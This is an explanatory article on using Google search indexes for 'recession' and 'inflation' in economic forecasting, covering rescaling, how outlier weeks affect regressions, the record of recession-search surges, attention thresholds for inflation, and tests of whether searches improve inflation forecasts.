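A few subjects also attract far more searches than thousands of others, as the comparison of Munich with Arnstorf showed, but this unevenness is separate from spikes over time. A less popular term can have huge spikes while a very popular one has a smooth index from week to week. According to a syndicated article that NDTV carried in September 2019, "recession" did not overtake Kim Kardashian in searches even at the height of the 2008 downturn. Unevenness across topics matters when a forecaster adds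 up many terms, because the most popular ones dominate the total, whereas spikes over time affect even a model with a single term.

### How one new peak changes the old values

The spring of 2025 also provides an example of rescaling. If a forecaster had downloaded the series when it ended with the week of 2 March 2025, the highest value would have been in August 2024, and Google would have set that week to 100 instead of 54. Dividing every value in the later download by 0.54 gives the values in the earlier one.

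| Week | Download ending 2 March 2025 | Download ending 27 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median week | 24 | 13 |
| 30 October 2022 | 59 | 32 |
| 4 August 2024 | 100 | 54 |
| 2 March 2025 | 57 | 31 |
| 9 March 2025 | not yet available | 100 |

A rule that raised an alarm whenever the index passed 50 would have flagged nine weeks in the earlier download, but only one of those nine in the later download.

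### What the extreme weeks do to a regression

A regression of some outcome y on the search index x estimates the slope

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

This is a weighted average of the slopes (y − ȳ)/(x − x̄) of the individual weeks, where each week has the weight

w = (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Because the distance from the mean is squared, the week of 9 March 2025 alone has 31 per cent of the total weight. The four extreme weeks together have 73 per cent, and the other 127 weeks have 27 per cent.

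Suppose that in those 127 weeks each extra point on the index goes with 1,000 more claims for unemployment benefit. Suppose also that in the four extreme weeks people search because of the news, and claims stay at the level that goes with an average index. The regression will then estimate 270 claims per point, which is much too low for ordinary weeks and too high for the next burst of news. If the index reached 100 in that burst, the model would forecast about 22,000 more claims than average when there is no reason to expect any.

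If claims happen to jump during a search spike for an unrelated reason, such as a hurricane, the estimated coefficient may instead be large even if searches normally have no relation to claims.

Out-of-sample tests do not remove the problem. Data up to 2 March 2025 contain only one extreme week, which would have a quarter of the weight in a model fitted to them. The following week's value, on the same scale, was 185, nearly twice the highest value in those data. The test result would depend mostly on how the outcome moved during three weeks of spring 2025, so it would be weak evidence of whether searches improve the forecast.

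### Logs, caps, ranks and spike indicators

Forecasters can reduce the influence of extreme weeks in several ways. The table shows the share of the variance that the same four weeks contribute after each treatment, again calculated from the Economic Policy Institute's values.

| Treatment | Share of variance from the four weeks | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | The full size of every spike | Most of the influence of ordinary weeks |
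| Logarithm | 36% | Proportional changes | Absolute differences; zeros have no logarithm |
| Cap at 34 | 19% | Exact values in ordinary weeks | Differences among the largest spikes |
| Ranks | 9% | The order of the weeks | The size of every change |
| Spike indicator | 97% | The timing of spikes | Their size and all ordinary variation |

Taking logs suits a search index because doubling from 10 to 20 then counts as much as doubling from 50 to 100. It lowers the kurtosis of "recession" from 22 to about 5, so the tail is still heavy. But it also gives more weight to noise at low values. A move from 7 to 8, which may be only rounding, becomes as large as a move from 86 to 98.

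Capping extreme values (winsorizing) leaves ordinary weeks unchanged. But with a cap of 34, the week of 9 March 2025 gets the same value as the last week of April, when the index was a third as high. The forecaster also has to choose the cap from past data, and nobody in 2023 could have known that 34 would later separate four spikes from the other weeks.

Ranking replaces each value with its position in the order from lowest to highest. Many weeks in this series have nearly the same value, so a rise from 12 to 13 moves a week up about 14 places, while a rise from 54 to 100 moves it up three. Ranks therefore reduce the effect of spikes on a model but make it very sensitive to small changes in quiet weeks.

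A spike indicator equals 1 in weeks of exceptional interest and 0 otherwise. One workable rule sets it to 1 when the index is more than three times its median over the previous 52 weeks. Rescaling does not affect this rule, apart from rounding, because it multiplies the index and its median by the same number. From the 53rd week on, the rule picks out exactly the four extreme weeks.

The best choice depends on whether the spikes help predict the outcome. If share trading surges in the same weeks as searches, a cap discards information from the most useful weeks. If the spikes are mostly people reading the news and the target is employment, a cap or a log will usually work better. A forecaster who is unsure can include both a capped index and a spike indicator, so that ordinary weeks and spikes have separate coefficients. The indicator's coefficient would still be estimated from only two episodes,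 August 2024 and spring 2025, because the three extreme weeks of 2025 were all part of the same tariff scare.

### Can anyone forecast the bursts?

Research on other kinds of online attention suggests that the shape of a burst depends on its cause. Riley Crane and Didier Sornette studied daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos in 2008. Views triggered by an outside event tended to jump suddenly and then fade, whereas interest that spread from person to person built up before its peak. Searches for "recession" look more like the first case. The index went 9, 19, 54, 14 in successive weeks around August 2024, and 18, 31, 100, 30 around the peak of March 2025. Weekly values are too coarse to confirm this, but they give little sign of a long build-up that a forecaster could have used.

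In *On the Predictability of Search Trends* (2009), Google researchers Shimshoni, Efron and Matias tested how well ordinary search series can be forecast from their own past. They took monthly search shares for the 10,000 most popular US queries, estimated each query's trend and seasonal pattern from January 2004 to July 2008, extended both for twelve months, and compared the forecasts with the actual shares. They called a query predictable if its average error was below 25 per cent, no single month's error reached 100 per cent, and the series met three further conditions, two of them on the stability of its seasonal pattern. About 54 per cent of the queries passed, with an average error of 12 per cent.

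To measure outliers, they removed the seasonal pattern from each series and calculated

deviation ratio = (share of the total that falls in the top tenth of months) / 0.1

A flat series has a ratio of 1. The ratio averaged 1.50 for predictable queries and 2.77 for unpredictable ones. Across ten categories, those with higher average ratios tended to have a smaller share of predictable queries (correlation −0.94). In health, the average ratio was 1.58 and 74 per cent of queries were predictable, compared with 2.49 and 35 per cent in entertainment. The same formula gives 2.8 for the weekly "recession" series, though monthly averages would be smoother.

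The correlation of −0.94 overstates the relationship because it compares category averages. For individual queries, the correlation between the deviation ratio and the forecast error was only 0.29. The measure is also partly circular. Shimshoni and colleagues calculated the ratio over all 67 months, including the twelve they were forecasting, so a query that suddenly surged in the final year would get both a high ratio and a large error. A forecaster in July 2008 could not have used it to tell which queries would be hard to predict.

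Those twelve months also included the worst of the financial crisis. Searches in the finance and insurance category peaked in September and October 2008, which had been low months in every earlier year. Pooling queries into whole categories helped, as it does with sampling noise, and 88 per cent of some 600 categories were predictable.

A search series that only follows the calendar is predictable, but it adds nothing to a model that already accounts for the time of year. Shimshoni and colleagues suggest looking at the gap between actual and forecast searches, and they found that searches about welfare and unemployment rose well above the forecast during the recession. For "recession", most of that gap comes from a few weeks of alarming news, so its value depends on whether the alarm was justified.

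### The record of recession alarms

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body, dates US recessions. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It has identified only two since 2004, when Google's data begin. The table compares them with well-known surges in searches for "recession".

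| Surge in searches | Main trigger | Did the NBER date a recession? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Rising unemployment, a large interest-rate cut, falling markets | Yes, December 2007 to June 2009 |
| August 2011 | Falling share prices | No |
| December 2018 | Falling share prices | None within a year |
| August 2019 | News of an inverted yield curve | Yes, February to April 2020, when the pandemic struck |
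| March 2020 | Pandemic shutdowns | Yes, the same recession, which had already begun |
| Mid-2022 | Expensive fuel, high inflation, falling share prices | No |
| August 2024 | A weak jobs report and a worldwide fall in share prices | No |
| March–April 2025 | Tariffs and falling share prices | No |

Reports of these surges use different measures. NDTV's article describes those of 2008, 2011 and 2019 using searches that included the current year, such as "recession 2008", which people typed to find recent news rather than definitions. By that measure, August 2019 exceeded January 2008. In December 2018, the Bangor Daily News (2018) reported that searches for the plain word were at their highest since November 2009. For 2022, GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* reported a fourfold rise after Russia invaded Ukraine. Newspapers write about surges that look dramatic, so a fixed statistical rule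 might produce a somewhat different list.

Surges in searches for "recession" have been poor warnings of one. Five of the eight surges had no recession within a year, and two, in January 2008 and March 2020, came after a recession had begun. Only the August 2019 surge came before a recession, and people searching then could not have been reacting to COVID-19, which had not yet appeared.

It now looks very unlikely that the NBER will announce a recession that began in spring 2025. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) dated the pandemic recession from February of that year, four months earlier, and the committee took a year to date the recession that began in December 2007. By late 2026, however, the spring 2025 surge in searches was some twenty months old, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) put output growth in the third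 quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent.

Searches may do better at recognising a recession that has just begun. Many Americans were looking up the recession in January 2008, eleven months before the NBER confirmed it. In *The 2007–2008 U.S. Recession*, Chen, So and colleagues (2015) used several search terms to identify the turning point sooner, noting that earlier methods usually signalled one at least five months late. That would be a useful nowcast, though the evidence again comes from only one recession.

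The best-known claim of advance warning comes from Canada. In *Predicting Recessions in Real-Time*, Tkacz (2013) found that searches for "recession" and "jobs" could have predicted the country's 2008–09 recession up to three months before it started. Tkacz warned that the data covered a very short period relative to business cycles and called the study illustrative. With only one recession in the sample, any series that happened to rise beforehand fits perfectly, and there is no way to estimate how often the signal would be wrong.

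Canada's downturn began in the autumn of 2008, but the United States had been in recession since the previous December. Canadians who searched for "recession" that summer may have been looking for news about the American one. Their searches could still help forecast Canadian output, since the two economies are closely linked, but might add little to a model that already included American data.

Pirschel (2016), in *Forecasting Euro Area Recessions in Real-Time*, estimated monthly recession probabilities for 2004 to 2013 with a model that combines economic series published at different frequencies. The model outperformed a recession index built from Google Trends. This result counts against using a recession search index on its own, but it does not show whether adding search data to the model would have improved it.

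### What the yield curve and jobless claims signalled

Conventional indicators give false alarms too. The yield curve compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. It "inverts" when short-term rates are higher, which usually means investors expect the central bank to cut rates. The gap between ten-year and two-year US rates turned negative in 2006, well before the 2007–09 recession. It turned negative again briefly in August 2019, and then stayed negative from July 2022 until late summer 2024 without a recession following. That last false alarm lasted far longer than the surge in searches, which had mostly subsided by mid-2023.

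In spring 2025, the yield curve did better than search volume. The ten-year rate stayed above the two-year rate while searches reached their record. The Economic Policy Institute compared the slowdown in several NBER indicators with the six months before the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions. Growth in payroll employment had slowed by 0.4 percentage points, against 1.4 and 0.8 before those recessions, and industrial production was growing faster than in 2024. One survey measure of employment had slowed more than before either recession, but the institute concluded that the standard indicators were not strongly signalling an imminent contraction.

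Weekly claims for unemployment benefit are even harder for search data to improve on, because they are available almost as quickly. Horrigan's *How recessions are declared* gives them as an example of a statistic that changes before a downturn. Claims stayed low during the recession scares of 2022, 2024 and 2025. In March 2020 they jumped from under 300,000 to more than three million in a single week, and the government published that figure within days. Neither claims nor searches gave much warning of that recession.

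Some search surges were reactions to the conventional indicators. News about the yield curve probably set off the one in August 2019. The one in August 2024 followed a weak jobs report that pushed the Sahm rule past its threshold. This rule signals a recession when average unemployment over three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest such average in the previous year. A model that already contained interest rates or unemployment would have included the same information before the public searched for it, so the searches would have added nothing. Worse, the model might have treated two versions of one false alarm as independent evidence.

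More elaborate models do not avoid such scares either. In February 2026 Moody's, a financial analysis company, had a model that put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 49 per cent, mainly because of weak labour data (Fortune, 2026). By late November, weekly jobless claims averaged 198,000, unemployment was 4.1 per cent and the Sahm reading was zero, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026). The New York Fed's yield-curve model then put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4 per cent (Pringle, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown in today’s booming economy*, 2026). The Moody's forecast runs until February 2027, so it has not yet failed.

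### Can recession talk cause a recession?

Searches might also matter if talk of a recession makes one more likely by frightening businesses and consumers, as a ThinkAdvisor column argued in August 2022. People who fear for their jobs postpone large purchases, which lowers other people's incomes and spreads the fear. Business investment is especially vulnerable to this fear because, as the Economic Policy Institute points out, it depends on what firms expect to earn years ahead, and those expectations can change quickly.

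The size of this effect depends on how much each round of cuts leads to the next. If every dollar of lost spending causes a further loss of f dollars through fear, the total loss from an initial cut of one dollar is

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f)

If f is 0.2, fear makes a downturn 25 per cent deeper, but if f is 0.8, fear makes it five times as deep and could turn a small scare into a serious recession. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of f.

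The column's evidence does not help much with that. It reports that in 2022 "recession" searches correlated 78 per cent with fuel costs and 82 per cent with the fall in share prices. Series that rise or fall steadily over the same few months nearly always correlate strongly. Expensive fuel can also prompt searches and directly reduce spending, even if the searches and the worry behind them have no effect of their own.

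Later events also suggest that f is not very large. No recession followed the alarm of 2022. *The Economy* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that sentiment among consumers, businesses and farmers fell to levels typical of recessions in the first half of 2026. Yet output grew by more than 2 per cent in every quarter that Pringle reports for the year. The Center also found that several key indicators had weakened, so pessimism may have done some harm without causing a recession.

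Governments also react to alarms. In April 2025, forecasters at Goldman Sachs made a recession their main scenario after the tariff announcements, then withdrew it when the administration paused the tariffs. If public fear or falling markets helped cause that pause, the alarm may have helped prevent the recession it seemed to predict. Separating these effects would require recession talk that rises for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as some local news outlets covering the subject more than others.

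### Who searched for tariffs

The national index may also hide differences in who was searching during the spring 2025 spikes. In *Who is Googling Trump's tariffs*, Donadelli and Gerotto (2025) compared searches for the topic "tariff" across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, using Google's index, which sets the place with the highest search share to 100 and scales the others accordingly. From 20 January to 20 April 2025, search interest tended to be lower where Donald Trump had a larger lead over Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, with a correlation of −0.79. Without the District of Columbia, an outlier where many people work on government policy, the correlation was −0.69.

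A closer analysis covered 23 days on which the United States or another country announced or introduced a tariff, and controlled for age, sex, income, inequality and education. In the simplest regression, each additional point of Trump's lead was associated with 0.23 points less search interest. A state where the lead was 20 points larger would therefore be about 5 points lower on the index. The political gap was clearest for tariffs the United States imposed and smaller for foreign retaliation, and there was no clear gap for tariffs that were only proposed.

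Donadelli and Gerotto attribute the result to greater concern among Harris supporters. They suggest that people who trust a leader feel less need to check what the leader's policies will do. This is plausible, but the data describe states, not individual voters. Harris voters may also follow trade news more closely, or work more often in businesses that need to know the tariff rates. During Joe Biden's presidency, the correlation with the 2020 vote was only −0.10 without the District of Columbia, which seems to support the political explanation. But Americans rarely searched for tariffs in those years, and the sampling noise at such low volumes would alone weaken any correlation.

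They did not study searches for "recession", but tariffs were the main trigger of the spring 2025 spikes in those searches, so the same groups may have been overrepresented. This matters more for forecasting household spending than for measuring public attention. If supporters of the party out of power search more whenever they dislike a policy, the mix of people searching changes when the presidency passes to the other party. A coefficient fitted under one president may then be wrong under the next, even if households' worries affect their spending exactly as before.

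## "Inflation": searches as a measure of household attention

Inflation is a better test than recession of whether searches measure attention. Statistical agencies publish its rate every month, whereas recessions are rare, and economists have a theory, called rational inattention, of how closely households should follow it. Under this theory, people ignore inflation as long as they lose little by doing so. A household that expects prices to rise by 2 per cent when they rise by 3 makes slightly worse decisions about saving and pay, so following the statistics may not be worth the trouble. A household that is wrong by six or seven points loses much more. If searches measure attention, they should barely respond to inflation while it is low and respond strongly once it is high.

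### Why people ignore low inflation

Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, treats attention as a trade-off between two costs. A forecasting mistake costs a person χ times its square, and each unit of information costs c. Before looking anything up, the person is uncertain about current inflation, with variance σ², and believes that a fraction ρ of any change in inflation will carry over into the next period. Attention γ is the share of that variance that the person removes by becoming informed. The best choice is

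γ = max{0, 1 − c / (2χρ²σ²)}

If c/(2χρ²) equals 1, someone whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points (a variance of 0.64) gives inflation no attention. γ is 0.56 at a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 0.89 at 3 points.

The inflation rate does not appear in the formula, so high inflation raises attention only if it makes people less certain about inflation, makes changes in inflation seem more lasting, or makes information easier to get, for example because newspapers put it on the front page. Pfäuti finds evidence for all three. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a threshold, but researchers have to estimate the inflation rate at which it lies.

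A search index also differs slightly from γ because it measures people's efforts to learn something rather than what they already know. Someone who looked up the inflation rate last week and still remembers it is well informed but adds nothing to this week's index.

### Estimating a threshold from searches

The best-known estimates come from Korenok, Munro and Chen (2022), in *Inflation and attention thresholds*, who compared inflation with Google searches for the word in 37 countries, using the local languages. Homeniuk (2025), in *Inflation Attention Threshold in Ukraine*, a master's thesis that applies their method to another country, sets out the regression. With y for the search index, x for inflation and τ for the threshold, it is

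y = a + b₁·x + u + error, when x is below τ

y = a + b₂·x + u + error, when x is at or above τ

where u is a constant that differs between countries. If people ignore low inflation, b₁ should be close to zero and b₂ clearly positive. The usual way to find τ is to try many possible values, fit the regression for each and keep the one that leaves the smallest squared errors. Trying many values always improves the fit somewhat, so researchers need a stricter significance test than for an ordinary regression.

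This method can produce a threshold estimate even when no threshold exists. If searches rose with the square of inflation, two straight lines would still fit the curve better than one, and the method would place a break somewhere along it.

Korenok and colleagues estimated a US threshold of 3.55 per cent. They found no statistically significant relationship between inflation and searches below that rate, and a strong one above it. The data run from 2004 to 2022, and US inflation exceeded 3.55 per cent in only a few spells, so the estimate depends on a few episodes. As a check, they counted tweets containing "inflation" in the 15 countries where more than 5 per cent of the population had a Twitter account in 2012. The US threshold from tweets was 3.39 per cent.

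Homeniuk's summary of the results sorts the 37 countries into three groups. In 15 of them, including Germany, France and Sweden, searches behave as in the United States. In another 12, including Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom, searches rise with inflation below the threshold but rise faster above it. Of these 27 countries, 20 have a threshold between 2 and 4 per cent. A later version of the work, *Inflation and Attention Thresholds* (Korenok, Munro and Chen, 2023), covers 38 countries and gives the same typical range.

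In the remaining 10 countries, searches respond more strongly below the estimated break than above it, so the break does not mark the point at which people start to pay attention. Turkey is the clearest case. Its inflation averaged 11 per cent, its break lies at 9.48 per cent, and Korenok and colleagues found no inattentive state there. The response may be weaker at high rates because people get used to high inflation, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the group also includes Japan and Switzerland, where inflation averaged less than 0.4 per cent.

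Thresholds tend to be higher where inflation is usually higher. The correlation between a country's average inflation and its threshold, calculated from the figures in Homeniuk's summary, is 0.88, or 0.81 without Turkey. This suggests that people notice inflation when it is unusual for their country, and that no single rate would work as a warning level everywhere. But the method produces part of this correlation by itself. It can only place a threshold among inflation rates that a country has had, so it could never place one at 2 per cent in a country where inflation rarely fell below 5.

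### Ukraine

Homeniuk expected an attention threshold of 10 or 11 per cent for Ukraine, where inflation averaged 13 per cent from 2007 to 2024. Using monthly data from January 2017 to January 2022, Homeniuk estimated it at 9.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.9 to 10.9. People may simply react to inflation reaching double digits.

Above the threshold, though, searches declined as inflation rose. The fitted index jumps from 55.1 to 65.5 at 9.9 per cent inflation, then falls by 2.7 points for each further percentage point, returning to its pre-jump level at about 13.8 per cent. The size of the jump is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −6.9 to 17.4. Homeniuk attributes the decline to people getting used to high inflation. They may also have learned what they wanted to know and stopped searching, in which case the index would be falling while people remained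 well informed.

The estimate leaves out the periods when the war was most intense. In 2014 and early 2015, inflation rose every month, to more than 50 per cent, while searches for "inflation" declined. Ukrainians had more urgent things to follow, and their searches for those things also lowered the index, because Google divides searches for a term by total searches. In the first two months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, the index for "news" rose fivefold. Dropping such periods makes sense for estimating a peacetime threshold, but they also show that the index can fail badly as a measure of how much inflation matters to people.

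Even in ordinary times, some searches have little to do with household budgets. The Ukrainian index tends to peak in November–December and March–May and to fall in the summer. Homeniuk suspects that students writing term papers contribute to this pattern. Seasonal adjustment removes the regular seasonal swings, but the students' searches still count towards the level of the index.

### The euro area and the years after the surge

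Buelens (2023), in *Googling "Inflation"*, found that searches in the euro area also rise at an accelerating rate as inflation increases. This pattern could fit either a smooth curve or a sharp threshold. Countries differed greatly in how much people searched and how strongly their searches responded to inflation.

In some countries, searches also rose after monetary policy decisions or when households' economic situation worsened. Buelens infers that households connect inflation with central banks and think about it when they are gloomy about the economy. This is plausible, but it makes the index harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that inflation has gone up, that the central bank has changed interest rates, or that people feel poorer for some other reason.

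The relationship also changes after a period of high inflation. Korenok and Munro (2024), in *The Rockets and Feathers of Inflation Attention*, found that in countries where inflation had returned to its pre-threshold level, searches were still two to three times as high as before inflation rose. The same inflation rate can therefore accompany very different amounts of searching, depending on people's recent experience of inflation. A threshold regression fitted to data up to 2022 cannot represent this, because it predicts the same search index for 2 per cent inflation in 2019 as in 2024.

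### A threshold from survey expectations

Pfäuti's own threshold of about 4 per cent does not come from searches. It comes from the University of Michigan's consumer survey for 1978 to 2024, which asks Americans what inflation they expect over the coming year. The idea is that attentive people correct their expectations quickly when they turn out to be wrong. If people treat changes in inflation as permanent, the updating rule is

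new expectation = old expectation + γ × (actual inflation − old expectation)

The estimate of γ is 0.18 below the threshold and 0.35 above it. If people expected inflation of 3 per cent and it turns out to be 5, they raise their expectation to about 3.4 per cent with the lower value and 3.7 with the higher one. Pfäuti's 2025 revision, *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)*, again finds a threshold at 4 per cent, above which attention doubles.

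Searches are supporting evidence in this work. A chart shows US searches for "inflation" rising with inflation. In a separate check on regional data, Pfäuti uses Google Trends as a proxy for attention and finds that supply shocks raised inflation more where attention was higher, even after controlling for inflation.

The survey goes back to 1978, so unlike search data, it covers the high inflation around 1980. Pfäuti also uses it to compare a threshold with a gradual increase in attention, and the threshold fits better. Within each of the two states, attention did not rise further with inflation. In the search data, however, above the threshold the index keeps climbing in the United States and falls in Ukraine. The two measures can behave differently because γ describes how far expectations move after a mistake, while the index reflects how often people look something up.

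### Tweets, newspapers and parliament

The table compares thresholds from searches with those from other material. The second French figure comes from Hubert's *Attention to inflation depends on its level*, a Banque de France blog post that uses tweets and press coverage from 2011 to 2022.

| Country | From Google searches | From other measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.55% | 3.39% (tweets); about 4% (survey expectations) |
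| France | 2.45% | About 2.5% (tweets and press) |
| Ukraine | 9.9% | About 9–10% (speeches in parliament) |

The agreement is close, especially for France. The US survey figure is slightly less comparable than it looks because Pfäuti uses annualized quarterly inflation, which moves faster than the usual year-over-year rate.

The Banque de France post found a similar non-linear pattern in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but the response above the threshold was much weaker in Italy and the Netherlands than in France and Germany. Korenok and colleagues likewise found that France and Germany resembled the United States, while Italy and the Netherlands fell into the intermediate group.

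These measures are not fully independent, however. Journalists, politicians and people on Twitter react to the same official announcements and often to one another, and many people search for what they have just read. A threshold in news coverage could therefore produce similar thresholds in the other measures, even if most households took no notice. Measures of what ordinary people know provide stronger evidence.

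### What people know about inflation

Bracha and Tang (2025), in *Inflation Levels and (In)Attention*, measured attention to inflation in two ways, using consumer surveys from the United States and the European Union. They used the share of respondents who answered "don't know" when asked about current inflation, and the size of the error among those who gave a figure. Both measures indicate that consumers pay more attention when inflation is higher.

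A "don't know" answer is a fairly direct sign of inattention, and a survey can record who gave it. Buelens and Lindén, in *Self-Reported and Revealed Inflation Inattention*, use the European Commission's consumer survey to compare inattention by gender, income, education and age. A national search index doesn't allow such comparisons. If searches for "inflation" double, attention could have spread to people who had never looked before, or the same well-educated people could be checking twice as often.

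Experiments provide a different kind of evidence. Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, gave randomly chosen households and firms information about inflation and measured how far their expectations moved. People who already know the inflation rate have little reason to change their minds when a researcher tells them. If w is the weight they put on the new information,

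expectation afterwards = (1 − w) × expectation before + w × information provided

then a small w means that they had been paying attention. Weber and colleagues found that households and firms in the United States and the euro area responded less to such information once inflation had risen.

This is compatible with Pfäuti, who takes a larger response as a sign of attention, because the information comes from different sources. Pfäuti measures how much people learn from inflation in their own lives, while the experiments measure how much they still have to learn when they are told the answer. An attentive person should score high on the first measure and low on the second.

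Between 2019 and 2022, people's incomes, moods and views of the government changed along with inflation, and any of these could affect both searches and survey answers. Random assignment is a major advantage because the groups that do and do not receive the information otherwise differ only by chance. But the comparison between years of low and high inflation is still not random, so the results do not prove that inflation alone made people attentive.

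Answers to open-ended survey questions, such as Gallup's about the country's most important problem, are closer to a measure of concern than searches are, because respondents have to think of inflation without a prompt and rank it above everything else. An index of searches for "inflation" alone can also miss attention to the prices that people notice most, since somebody worried about the cost of fuel may well search for "gas prices" instead. *The demand and supply of information about inflation* (Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2022) also includes "inflation rate" and "price increase", which helps, though these are still rather formal phrases.

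Surveys, experiments and searches all indicate that people pay more attention when inflation is high, and the available estimates of the threshold for the United States lie between about 3.4 and 4 per cent. The results differ on what happens above the threshold and on how quickly attention fades. The surveys and experiments give good reason to treat a lasting rise in searches as a rise in attention, but much less reason to treat every movement in the index as a change in attention.

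### The fall in searches in the summer of 2021

The United States in 2021 is the most awkward case for the search index. In August, Axios reported that searches for "inflation" and "hyperinflation" were at less than a fifth of their early May highs. Yet annual consumer price inflation rose from 4.2 per cent in April to 5.3 per cent in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both figures are above the thresholds from searches, tweets and survey expectations, so attention should have been high in both months and, if anything, higher in August.

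The timing of the peak is also odd. The government did not publish the April figure until 12 May. Before then, the latest figure available was March's 2.6 per cent, well below every US threshold. People may have noticed rising prices in shops before the statistics came out, but a sudden burst of searches lasting a few days looks more like a reaction to news or commentary.

However, the comparison with May does not show that attention had returned to normal, because a peak is a poor baseline, as it was for "recession". If the index usually stood at 10 and reached 100 in early May, a value of 19 in August would be less than a fifth of the peak but still almost twice the usual level. A comparison with 2019 or 2020, which Axios did not make, would have better tested whether Americans had become inattentive again.

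People may also have needed to search only once. Axios remarked that inflation had been absent for so long that Americans could be forgiven for looking it up. Someone who learned in May what inflation was, and that it was rising, had less to look up in August. The search index would miss that person, even though the survey measures would still count them as attentive.

The episode shows that the index can drop by four-fifths within three months while inflation rises. A forecaster would have had little basis for reading that drop as households losing interest, and therefore predicting that their inflation expectations would settle down. The episode does not refute the thresholds, which describe how searches and inflation move together over many years.

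### Does the news drive the searches?

Axios concluded that media "handwringing" drove searches for "inflation" more than retail prices did. Axios did not test this, but the summer of 2021 is consistent with it. So are the rises in searches that Buelens found after monetary policy decisions, since few households would notice an interest-rate decision on the day unless the media reported it.

The usual reply is that people come to pay attention to inflation through the news, since no household can calculate a national price index from its own shopping. The ECB's *Monitoring attention to inflation in the news* (2025) measures attention by how prominently newspapers in the four largest euro-area countries cover inflation. It found that coverage moved closely with consumers' perceptions of past inflation and their short-term expectations, both when inflation rose and when it fell. In Pfäuti's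 formula, more coverage lowers c, the cost of information, and so raises attention.

Some evidence also suggests that people learn from the coverage. Pfäuti cites research by Larsen and co-authors showing that news coverage predicts households' inflation expectations, and by Lamla and Lein showing that heavier coverage makes those expectations more accurate. That improvement would be hard to explain if news only made people curious.

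The reply supports using the index to measure attention, but not to measure concern or to show that households have noticed rising prices for themselves. For those uses, it matters a great deal whether a supermarket bill or a television segment prompted the search.

Adding news coverage to the same regression would not settle whether inflation affects searches. If inflation affects searches only by prompting newspapers to write about it, the coefficient on inflation would fall to zero once the model included coverage. This would look like proof that inflation has no effect, even though it caused the coverage that led people to search.

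It is unclear whether a count of newspaper headlines measures the supply of information about inflation or the demand for it. Marcellino and Stevanovic treated searches as the demand and the number of *Wall Street Journal* headlines about inflation as the supply. In *Inflation, Attention and Expectations* (2025), a later study with Briand, they used an almost identical headline count to measure the attention of professionals. Both readings are reasonable, since editors print what they think their readers already want to know.

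A more useful test would look at months in which coverage jumped for reasons unrelated to prices, such as a political dispute over who should run the central bank. If searches rose in those months and fewer people answered "don't know" in surveys, the news would have made the public better informed. If the survey answers stayed the same despite the rise in searches, the index would have measured little more than curiosity.

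## "Inflation": whether searches improve inflation forecasts

A search index can track households' attention fairly well and still be of little use for forecasting inflation, because many people who search for "inflation" are reacting to price rises already in the official figures. Searches improve a forecast only if they contain information that past inflation and the usual indicators don't. They might, because people notice higher petrol prices weeks before the statistics come out, or because attention changes how workers and firms set wages and prices.

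The most detailed recent test is in *Inflation, Attention and Expectations*, where Briand, Marcellino and Stevanovic add one of two attention measures to a range of US forecasting models. The measures are the monthly Google index for "inflation" and the share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines that contain that word or a closely related one.

### The models

The benchmark predicts the annual inflation rate π from two earlier values:

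π(t+h) = c + ρ₁·π(t−1) + ρ₂·π(t−2) + error

At the end of month t, the forecaster predicts inflation h months ahead. The latest available rate is for month t−1, because the agency has not yet published the figure for month t. At the end of May 2022, for example, the last two rates were 8.5 per cent for March and 8.3 per cent for April, which gave no indication that inflation would reach 9.1 per cent in June.

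Briand and colleagues then add variables step by step, up to

π(t+h) = c + ρ₁·π(t−1) + ρ₂·π(t−2) + β·Z(t) + δ₁·Claims(t) + δ₂·E(t) + error

Z is either searches or headlines. Claims is the number of new claims for unemployment benefit, an indicator of the economy's strength. E is expected inflation over the next 12 months, taken from the University of Michigan's consumer survey or from Blue Chip, a monthly poll of professional forecasters. With claims and expectations included, the equation is a version of the New Keynesian Phillips curve, a theory in which inflation depends on expected inflation and the strength of the economy. The largest models also include three "factors", weighted averages that summarise a database of more than a hundred monthly US series.

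They refit every model each month on the data up to that point and test it on the 171 months from January 2010 to March 2024.

### One month ahead

The table shows their results for consumer prices one month ahead. Each number is a model's mean squared error divided by the benchmark's. A value of 0.94 means that the mean squared error is 6 per cent smaller but the typical error is only about 3 per cent smaller, so gains look larger here than in the ratios of absolute errors that Choi and Varian used.

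| Variables besides past inflation | All months: no attention measure | With searches | With headlines | Highest-inflation tenth: no attention measure | With searches | With headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Claims | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Claims, Michigan expectations | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Claims, Blue Chip expectations | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
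| Claims, Michigan expectations, factors | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Over the whole period, searches add almost nothing to forecast accuracy. Adding them alone lowers the ratio by 0.01. Adding them to a model that already includes two long-established series, claims and Michigan expectations, leaves the ratio at 0.94, the same as without them.

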